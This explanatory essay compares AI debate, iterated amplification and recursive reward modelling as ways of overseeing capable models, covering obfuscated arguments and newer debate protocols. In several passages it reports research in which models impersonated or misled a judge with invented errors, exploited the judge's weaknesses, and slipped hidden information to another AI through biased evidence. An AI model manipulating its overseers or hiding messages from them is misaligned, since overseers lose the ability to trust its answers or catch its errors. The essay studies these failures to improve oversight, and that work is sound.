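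To address overconfidence, the team made a different change, adopting a scoring rule under which debaters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate 98% of the time, so a rule that counts wins rewards exaggeration. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less.

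The rule Barnes liked best was cross-examination, which deals with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument, and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another. Each part looked fine to a judge who saw only that part. Barnes first considered making debaters write down all their claims in advance, but nobody can anticipate every question a hostile opponent might ask. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested instead saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and questioning the copy later.

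The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the bubble, it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it commits to one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that depends on the other. If it answers at random, repeated questioning exposes the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

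### A mistake neither side can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct one in formal logic, where an if-then statement is false only if its first part is true and its second is false.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. Then she makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that F is false but has to guess which claim to challenge. Alice defends the challenged claim in the same way, using another statement whose truth neither of them knows.

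After ten rounds, the debate could have ended in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 places, only one of which contains a false statement. Bob has an even chance of choosing correctly in each round, so he reaches the false statement in one debate out of 1,024, and Alice wins the other 99.9%.

Bob can truthfully tell the judge that the argument has a flaw he can't find, but a liar could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, however honest, but rejecting it lets Alice's false argument win. Checking statements at random doesn't help much, because the judge would have to check 512 of the 1,024 for an even chance of finding the false one.

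A judge who makes occasional mistakes would struggle even with an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments for two of the physics problems. Each already had more than 20 steps with less than half of its tree expanded. To favour the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

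A more familiar example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Alice could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that a mistake in the short proof behind his primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. In physics, they saw no similar sign that an argument was dishonest. Honest arguments were long too, and they too differed from the reasoning that had originally convinced the debater. An expert may know from experience that a problem is simpler in terms of energy than in terms of forces, but needs a long argument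 to convince a layperson who lacks that experience.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap for AI systems. A model may be able to settle a question with a short computation in its own terms, while the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out. In debate, the short version was supposed to guide the debaters through the long one. An obfuscated argument leads them into parts of the long version where the short one doesn't help.

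Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if random checking would be likely to expose a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. The opponent therefore loses the advantage it seemed to have when a large argument tree contains one isolated error. In theory, cross-examination had extended debate to problems whose proofs are exponentially long. With debaters of limited strength, Barnes and Christiano could vouch for debate only on problems whose proofs are short enough to write out and check.

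### How strong is the evidence?

The physics debates show that people can write obfuscated arguments, but not how often such arguments win. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. They had written the arguments and judged them hard to refute, without systematically asking other experts to find the flaws. It was less clear that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because liars had easier tricks.

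None of the AI debates described in the previous section produced a confirmed obfuscated argument. Most ended after one or two objections, too few to hide a mistake ten levels down. Irving has argued on LessWrong that the oversight experiments since 2020 were too small to detect the problem. Elasky and Nakasako's February 2026 debates come closest, because their judge did so badly when both debaters were wrong, but the results don't show whether the debaters could have found the errors.

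A study designed to detect obfuscation would need to measure both how often the opponent recognises that a conclusion is false and how often it can identify the false step. A model that did well at recognising false conclusions but badly at finding the false step, even after training, would be vulnerable. Most debate experiments report judge accuracy, which doesn't separate these two abilities.

### Does amplification avoid the problem?

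Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an "important quantitative limitation for both IDA [iterated amplification] and Debate". One of them explained in the comments that the equivalent in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Such a decomposition can look just like a good one unless someone expands all of it.

The RSA number shows how this could happen without a liar. Suppose H, the person in amplification, wants to know whether the number is prime. H divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and asks a copy of the model about each range. Every copy answers that there is probably no factor in its range. All but one are right, and H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. H would have gotten the correct answer by asking for the result of a primality test instead.

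In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that any form of scalable oversight could run into the problem once AI systems are beyond what people can reliably supervise. That includes amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. He wasn't certain this would happen but thought the chance was "pretty good". He argued that even a superintelligent model has limits, and may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it. A false claim could then win because the model didn't find the evidence that would refute it.

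This is a good argument that amplification can't detect obfuscated errors any better than debate can. If one answer in 1,024 is wrong, training on a random sample of questions is no more likely to reach it than Bob's guesses are. But Irving also mentions a model with an incentive to win. Debate creates that incentive and the supervised form of amplification doesn't, so in amplification a bad decomposition arises only by accident.

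That difference favours amplification, although adding reinforcement learning would reduce it. Its importance depends on how much rarer accidental obfuscation is than deliberate obfuscation, and there seems to be no data on this. Obfuscated arguments therefore cancel much of debate's advantage in finding errors, but they don't show that amplification is better overall.

### What Barnes and Christiano did next

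Both began to think about an approach called learning the prior, later known as imitative generalisation, rather than returning to amplification. The approach is meant to handle knowledge that a model has picked up from data and can't justify step by step.

Barnes explained imitative generalisation to Filan with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photos is standing in snow, a model may learn to call any dog in snow a husky. Imitative generalisation would instead search for written instructions that help people label the training photos correctly and that seem plausible to them in advance. People who know roughly what dogs are would prefer a description of a fluffy, wolf-like animal to a rule about snow. They would then use the instructions to label new photos, and the model would learn from their labels.

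For harder subjects, the instructions would be far too long to read, so people would need debate or amplification to assess them. The new approach therefore supplemented both methods. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work.

By April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano was starting his own research organisation. Both cited the problem of obfuscated arguments as a reason for the new line of research. Barnes said that it made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that changing the rules couldn't fix it. She didn't say that it was why Christiano left OpenAI, and she gave no reason for ending her own work on debate. Irving continued to work on debate, although he said in 2026 that he had fully understood the problem only a couple of years earlier.

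### Letting the opponent be unsure

In the RSA example, H could have avoided the mistake by asking the copies for probabilities. If the copies knew the number wasn't prime, each would have said its range had about a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the smaller factor. These chances add up to one, so H would have known to expect a factor in one of the ranges.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol built around this idea. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Bob only has to express the right amount of doubt, even if he can't find the flaw.

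In the simplest case, a claim depends on ten subclaims that a person can check directly. The designers choose a number, ρ, that sets how fast the stakes rise.

1. Alice says that the main claim is true, and Bob states a probability for it. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Alice gains 1/ρ² if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists her ten subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for the combinations. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the main claim would follow. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's first probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other. The stake is 1/ρ.
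3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. A person checks it, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the truth and Bob's figure. The stake is 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In a deeper debate, the second step repeats at every level and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each time, so human judgment always carries the most weight.

Suppose one of the ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and says that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent, and Alice gains nothing in the first two steps. In the third, she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. Bob can now object that there is a flaw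 somewhere without losing.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Bob could raise the same doubts about a sound argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. If Bob is honest, she gains 1/ρ² from the first step and nothing afterwards. If he bluffs with the figures above, she gains nothing until the third step, where she gains 0.1 for certain. With ρ = 2, Bob does better by bluffing, because he loses 0.1 instead of 0.25. With ρ = 10, he does worse by bluffing, because he would have lost only 0.01 by being honest.

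The right value of ρ depends on how easily small errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is only 10-stable, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false.

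An argument based on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two-thirds of them find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. If each had a 25% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to fail, but with any smaller chance it would hold at least some of the time. This argument is 4-stable, however many studies there are.

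The main theorem covers a debate with d levels. If Alice can answer all her subclaims correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average earnings to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error, η. This limit holds whether or not her decomposition is stable, so obfuscated arguments earn Alice no more than the error term allows. Unstable honest arguments can lose, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward lying.

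Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

Bob needs a lot of computation, on the order of q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η² operations, each of which may be a call to Alice's model. Here q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question. With ten subclaims, 2³ᵠ alone is about a billion, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers. The training signal is also weak. With six levels and ρ = 4, getting a useful signal takes on the order of 4,000 debates, compared with about a million if Bob picked among ten subclaims at random.

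The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

### An opponent who picks at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of stable problems but don't ask Bob for any probabilities. At each level:

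1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines her marks, and she loses if the result isn't the answer she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the marks. If the figure is above a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the bottom, a person checks Alice's answer.

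The calculation in the second step uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to stability. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their sum as small as possible, and this minimum is the sensitivity. He then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting the subclaims she marked wrongly would change it, so they have a total weight of at least 1. Since all the weights add up to at most ρ, Bob picks a wrongly marked subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

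After d levels, a single run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is one in 64, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 970,299 statements at the bottom. How much of the work of checking them Bob saves depends on the kind of argument.

| How 99 papers support each claim | Sensitivity (ρ) | Runs needed grow with ρ³ |
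|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds agree, and a majority is enough | About 4 | 64 |
| 50 agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 have to be right | 99 | 970,299 |

In the last row, as in a mathematical proof where every step is necessary, the protocol saves nothing.

Li and colleagues prove two stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate offers. Their protocol catches a false answer to any individual question, given enough runs, while the earlier one works on average over many questions. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in a game where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

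They also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Even a checker who sees the whole tree and has Bob's honest help needs about ρᵈ human judgments to reliably tell a true conclusion from a false one. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that gives answers without the reasoning behind them. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but its debaters have to work through the entire tree.

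Unlike the opponent Irving and Christiano had in mind, this Bob doesn't know where the mistake is. He needs no knowledge of the subject, since he only solves an optimisation problem and picks at random. A simple program could do his job, and it could check an amplification tree in the same way if the tree used an agreed rule for combining answers. So the repair recovers an efficient check for stable arguments, but it relies on the structure of the argument and gives little reason to prefer debate to amplification.

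### From theorems to real models

Both protocols work only if important questions have stable decompositions, and neither paper establishes how many do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions fall into two groups. Debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. But many practical arguments have features of both. For example, a plan to secure a computer network might draw on hundreds of studies and still fail because of one wrong setting.

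The theorem about prover-estimator debate also establishes only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure can't be run, and leave it to experiments to show whether ordinary training produces a good enough estimator. Irving, who had helped design the protocol, told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

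The newer protocol doesn't need Bob to learn anything difficult, but Alice still has to know the correct answer to every subclaim she might have to defend. It also assumes that the person at the bottom never makes a mistake. If that person were wrong 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest Alice would have only about a 15% chance of winning all 190 runs. The judge could allow a few losses, but a true answer would lose 1% of runs and a false one might lose only 2.5%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 760 runs, four times as many as with a perfect judge.

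## What reasons remain for preferring amplification?

If the judge accepts a misleading argument, the debater earns the same reward as for a sound one. In the original form of iterated amplification, the model learns by imitating answers that a person and their assistants have already produced, so it gains nothing by making its answers more convincing than theirs.

### Copying an answer or selling it

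In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to impersonate its judge. When the judge was weaker still, the model wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced". Training a model to imitate people should avoid this kind of behaviour, because people don't write such things in worked solutions.

In one test from that experiment, the researchers instructed the critic to push a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, the judge believed it, and training didn't correct this, although the solver still became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary critic. In another test, they trained only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they used the correct answers to set its reward. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict,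 evidently because persuading this judge was harder than recognizing a correct solution.

Training a model to persuade can still help a judge if an opponent argues back. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain of 4 percentage points in judge accuracy from debate training, but no such gain from training a consultant, which argues unopposed. Neither study included a model trained by imitation, so while they show that an opponent makes persuasion safer, they don't show that debate is safer than imitation.

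Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a more general case for imitation. They reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. Their conclusion applies most directly to the first round of amplification, when the model imitates a person. In later rounds, the model imitates a person working with AI helpers, which is safe only if the whole team is safe to imitate. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a doubt about even the first round. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to reproduce them may become a planner itself, with no guarantee that it will have the same goals.

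### Why Irving and Christiano wanted more than imitation

Irving said in the 2018 forum exchange that he didn't want to rely on amplification's gentler training. His reason was that anyone who relies on it can't also claim that amplification has no "bad global minima", meaning dangerous models that would score perfectly on the training objective, and can only hope that training won't find one.

Christiano's doubts were more practical. He thought copying an expert exactly is usually much harder than doing the expert's task, and in amplification the expert is a team more capable than the model. The model can therefore copy the team only approximately, and may get the important parts wrong. For example, a robot that moves its arm almost as a person does may still miss the glass it is reaching for. Rewarding the robot for holding the glass would teach it which part of the movement to get right.

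Christiano expected to combine imitation with reinforcement learning for this reason. The combination needs a reward that the model can't easily game, so the overseer has to know enough about how the model reached its answer. He called this problem informed oversight. Since he thought researchers would have to solve it under any approach, he saw no benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning.

Dai's question about designing a cryptosystem tests how far imitation alone can go. In reply, Christiano proposed a tree in which each level takes two attempts from the level below, adds one random candidate, and keeps the best of the three. A tree with *n* levels therefore considers 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, which is about a million for twenty levels. If one random candidate in a million breaks the code, a twenty-level tree has about a 65% chance of finding one.

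A successful attack on a code is easy to recognise, but if the question is which economic policy to adopt, Christiano's tree may find the one proposal in a million that merely sounds best to the person comparing them. The model would then learn by imitation to produce a proposal that was selected for being persuasive. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the reinforcement-learning version of amplification as a search for the answer that an amplified overseer would rate most highly. Christiano's tree does the same search over a smaller set of answers.

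Christiano agreed that for some problems, the only option is to try things and see what works. He thought the team would then have to "sanitize" the candidates while generating or evaluating them. In his view, they would have to do this whether the search happened in training or inside the tree. So imitation reduces the pressure to persuade, but only on questions that people can split without such a search.

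### Amplification with reinforcement learning

Christiano described how amplification would usually work with reinforcement learning. On the vacation question, it would go like this:

1. The model writes two answers, say "Alaska" and "Bali".
2. H decides which is better, and training rewards the model for answers that H is likely to prefer.
3. To decide, H asks the model subquestions, such as whether the passport will arrive in time.
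4. The model treats each subquestion as a new question. It aims for the reply that H would prefer in a comparison like the first one, with further subquestions to help.

The first three steps are very close to debate. H chooses the subquestions here, whereas in debate the debaters do, but Christiano considered this difference incidental because H can ask, "What subquestion should I ask next?" He thought the most important remaining difference was the reward for each subanswer.

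| Method | Aim of the main answer | Aim of a subanswer |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification by imitation | Match the team's answer | Match the team's answer to the subquestion |
| Amplification with reinforcement learning | Be the answer H prefers | Be the answer H prefers to the subquestion |
| Debate | Win the debate | Help one side win the debate |

Under amplification, a copy's best answer to the passport question mentions both the delay and the faster service. In a debate, Alice is defending Alaska, so her best move is to mention only the delay and hope Bob doesn't know about the faster service. Amplification gets the full answer without relying on Bob. But the copy has no reason to mention that the airline flying to Bali is about to go bankrupt, while Alice would bring it up at once.

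The copy still gains by making H prefer its answer about passports, so some pressure to persuade returns at every level of the tree. Kenton and colleagues tested something like the first two steps in a preliminary experiment where the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge who saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The judge couldn't ask subquestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped.

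They also trained models on only a fifth of the problems and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Their explanation is that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that found one such weakness could exploit it in its answers throughout an amplification tree.

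### Steps that someone can inspect

Someone who doubts an amplified answer can go back through the subquestions and check any reply that looks wrong. Each reply should make sense on its own, and its author had no stake in the main answer. A debate transcript is harder to check this way, because each debater chose what to mention in order to win. Irving acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that debaters might be rationalising, giving arguments that aren't the reasons behind their answers.

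Distillation removes much of this advantage, since the finished model answers in one step. Someone could put the model back in a team and ask the subquestions again, but the replies would show how a team can reach the answer, not how the model reached it. Legible steps can also be unreliable. In Ought's experiments, judges who saw only one step of an argument often overlooked missing evidence.

Debate can offer a similar record. Irving described three ways of using trained debaters: accept their first answer, simulate a thousand debates about it, or judge some debates in person and explore the objections that seem important. A user who chose the third would see many of the considerations on both sides.

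None of these records reveals what a model was thinking. Irving wanted interpretability tools for this, because without them nobody can check a debater's claim that its opponent had a malicious thought. He expected that an advanced model's thoughts might be too complex for people to describe without something like debate or amplification. If he was right, inspecting a model's reasoning is a problem for both methods.

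### Deciding how to decide

People who start by asking how to decide, as Christiano and Stuhlmüller were inclined to, can choose a standard before they know which answer it favours. A traveller might decide that cost matters twice as much as weather before looking up prices. In a debate that opens with Alice proposing "Alaska" and Bob proposing "Bali", Alice would argue that scenery matters most and Bob that warmth does, so the judge would choose a standard already knowing which debater it helps.

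Irving preferred to start from concrete answers, but he thought debate could still address questions about method. A debate about what someone should do would have to cover ethics, and even metaethics, wherever these affected the answer. In the 2018 exchange, he also suggested that a better understanding of good debates could lead to better instructions for judges, which would settle part of the method in advance for many questions.

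A judge could also hold a separate debate about how to choose a destination before anyone proposes one. If the debaters didn't yet know which destination they would defend, they would have little reason to favour a standard that suited it. This would take an extra debate, but amplification also needs extra work to decide how to choose. The need to settle the method first is therefore a good reason to change the order of questions in a debate, but a weaker reason to abandon debate.

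### When the verdict is right

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael asked whether solving debate would solve alignment, and mentioned an argument that it would because people could ask a truthful model what they needed to know. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a problem that could remain even if every debate ended in the right verdict.

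Suppose a debater defending the true claim that a bridge is unsafe also tries to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which isn't under debate. It can support its claim with true evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a belief about the cause that nobody has examined.

Holland and colleagues give the debater two objectives, Φ for its task performance and Ψ for its hidden aim. It maximises the average value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it puts on the hidden aim, while keeping its average task performance above an acceptable level, γ. If several strategies win about equally often, the debater can pick the one that best serves its hidden aim and still win almost as often.

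They apply this model to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step of a computation and a random draw decides the outcome. Alice knows a hidden fact, Q, which is either +1 or −1. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds ΔQ, a small bias whose sign depends on Q. Ψ is the number of bits of information about Q in the judge's view of the debate.

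Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors, because honest estimates vary too. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself returns "yes", so the bias hardly affects the result. Here d is 150K rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the final answer is to the probabilities. They also prove that if every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, the information about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off.

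With K = 1, Alice can shift each probability by nearly 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. Suppose the computation has 5.76 million steps that are each close to a coin toss. Someone who knew the true probabilities could guess Q correctly about 98% of the time by counting the outcomes, even though no single step would look wrong.

No human judge would notice such a pattern. Ψ counts information available in the transcript even if the judge doesn't understand it, so the theorem is better evidence that a debater could pass hidden messages to another AI system than that it could manipulate a person. Some leakage also occurs without any hidden aim. In another of the paper's examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half. An honest random search reveals which half that is with 75% accuracy, just by returning a correct result. The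 bridge example is closer to ordinary persuasion, but the theorems don't measure how selective evidence changes people's beliefs. A judge who suspected a hidden aim in the bridge debate could ask for a second debate about the cause of the damage.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias over the last W steps, as well as an error in a single step. Averaging over those steps makes smaller biases detectable, down to about 1/(d√W). With K = 1, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1/2,400. An honest Alice would still win at least 60% of debates when the correct answer is "yes", while an Alice with that bias would win less than 1%. But the judge has to do more work. If the judge collected the original protocol's 20 million opinions for each of 256 steps, the total would be about 5 billion.

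The framework covers any exchange between AI systems and a checker, so amplification has the same weakness. A copy answering a question about the bridge also chooses which true facts to mention. Imitation has an advantage in principle, because it trains the model to match the team's whole answer, including the choice of evidence, while debate rewards only the verdict. This might prevent an obvious slant but would do little about a very small one. At a step that should be a coin toss, a bias of 1/2,400 raises the usual imitation loss by only about 0.0000003, which would hardly affect training.

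### Debates between amplified models

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to keep the advantages of both methods in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). He proposed holding debates between teams, each consisting of a person with access to the model, instead of between copies of the model alone:

1. A team makes an argument about the question.
2. A team decides whether that argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the debate continues with another argument.
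3. When the debate ends, a team judges whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
4. The model trains on the reward for winning and also learns to imitate what the teams produced.

A further penalty discourages catastrophic behaviour, and each argument comes with a record of how the team produced it, which others can inspect with transparency tools. The debate reward encourages the model to find arguments the person wouldn't have thought of, while imitation keeps its behaviour close to the team's.

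The designers can move between the two methods. If a team accepts the first argument, no debate follows and the model learns by imitation alone. This reserves debate for questions that amplification handles badly. The designers can also change the weight of each objective, and could reduce the debate reward to zero by the end of training.

A hybrid's behavior depends heavily on how its objective weights imitation against debate reward. Suppose the teams would use some misleading argument 1% of the time, and using it raises the expected debate reward by 1. Hubinger left open how to measure the distance between the model and the teams, but one common choice is KL divergence multiplied by a penalty coefficient, β. The model's best strategy then multiplies the teams' odds of using the argument by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the model uses it 2.7% of the time, but with β = 0.2, it does so 60% of the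 time. A hybrid can therefore have most of debate's persuasion problem despite being trained partly to imitate.

Another objection, from a commenter, was that the case for honest debate relies on both sides playing to win, but the people in Hubinger's teams aren't players. The commenter compared this to advising someone at rock-paper-scissors who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The best advice is then paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%, instead of a third each. If a model learned to offset people's quirks like this, its advice would differ from the answers it was steering them toward, and imitating the team would push its answers in another direction.

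Hubinger was not very worried, because "I mostly want this process to limit to amplification rather than debate". He clearly preferred amplification and saw debate as an aid to training it. He thought it "quite questionable" whether the trained model would pursue the intended goal, and his proposal included no experiment. Later that year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assessed proposals by whether they had a safe objective, whether the model would adopt it, and whether the method could compete on training cost and performance. The hybrid was an attempt to make amplification more competitive while keeping its objective.

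Later researchers have combined the methods in other ways. Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, splits claims into subclaims but keeps the two opposing sides. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) removes the contest. Its judges read critiques, and critiques of those critiques, and can reject both sides or accept an answer that both support. Like debate, the process follows one line of criticism instead of covering every subquestion. Its critics aren't rewarded for winning, so they have less reason to bluff, but also less reason to keep looking for hard-to-find flaws.

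## Which method did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pursue?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic pursued debate, while OpenAI, where both debate and amplification began, made recursive reward modelling its main direction. OpenAI also gave the most explicit reason for passing over amplification, in an argument for recursive reward modelling. Google DeepMind has worked towards debate since at least 2022 and trained models with it in 2026. Anthropic took up a modified form of debate in 2023.

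### OpenAI's third method

In March 2019 Irving told the Future of Life Institute that amplification was the first of OpenAI's techniques for supervising very capable systems, and that debate was "a version of that". The work at the time was simpler than either. A language model answered a question and a person judged the answer, which Irving called zero-step or one-step debate. Next, the same model would write a counterargument, with the reward reversed to favour showing that the answer was wrong. Irving liked this plan partly because it was ordinary language modelling, so safety researchers could reuse whatever made models more capable.

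Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on learning from human feedback and recursive reward modelling (Filan, 2023, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Suppose a model proposes a plan for a transit system that nobody can evaluate alone. Under recursive reward modelling, a second model names the plan's biggest weakness, and a person decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters. That judgment trains both models. The person splits up only the evaluation, not the planning, and can use another assistant if the weakness is too hard to judge. The first two steps look much like a debate, as Leike has acknowledged, but the person is more closely involved than in debate and the models don't have to work in text.

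*Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described this as OpenAI's "main direction". It still named debate and iterated amplification as techniques the company wanted to use. Its examples of the main direction included a model that found quotations on the web to help people check facts, and one that criticised its own summaries. With these criticisms, people found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong.

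They also gave the book-summarising project as an example, because the model's chapter summaries helped people evaluate its summary of the whole book. A year earlier, Wu and colleagues had described the same project as a form of iterated amplification. Counting the projects under each name is therefore a poor way to tell which method OpenAI had given up.

### Why Leike preferred it

Leike explained his choice in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written soon after ChatGPT came out. He noted that some people class recursive reward modelling as a kind of iterated amplification, with the assistant doing the amplifying and training on human feedback doing the distilling. Most people, though, use the term for the version in which a model imitates the team. Leike objected that this version doesn't take advantage of the fact that evaluating work is generally easier than producing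 it. Someone demonstrating a good answer has to produce it, even if they have help, while someone grading it only has to recognise that it's good.

This is a reason to prefer verdicts to demonstrations, but it doesn't favour debate over amplification with reinforcement learning. Leike thought debate relied on the same fact only "to some extent".

Part of Leike's evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Two separate committees make the same decision to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees covered about 39% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and two committees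 can also agree on a mistake. Leike himself gave counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else forged it, and rewriting a program from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw that a malicious author has hidden in it.

He was also encouraged by an OpenAI experiment that compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could say what the flaw was. The gap was surprisingly small, although it didn't shrink in larger models. The result is relevant to debate because an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can tell that it is flawed but struggles to say where. But the experiment used short summaries, whose flaws are easy to find, so the small gap is weak evidence about long arguments.

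Leike accepted that recursive reward modelling would fail on tasks where evaluation is no easier than doing the work. Suppose a model writes code that relies on its intuition that some number is prime, but can't justify that intuition. An assistant would point out the missing evidence, and the evaluator would reject the code whether or not the model was honest. People would lose some good work and have to do those tasks less efficiently. This deals with unsupported claims, but in an obfuscated argument every step has some support and nothing appears to be missing, so it's harder to see what would prompt the evaluator to reject it.

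He accepted these limits because he only wanted a system good enough to do alignment research, which could then help find better methods. The proofs about what debate and amplification could achieve with perfect players matter much less if a method only has to last for a few generations of models.

### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. It planned to use AI to help with evaluation, study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't, and automate the search for bad behaviour. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

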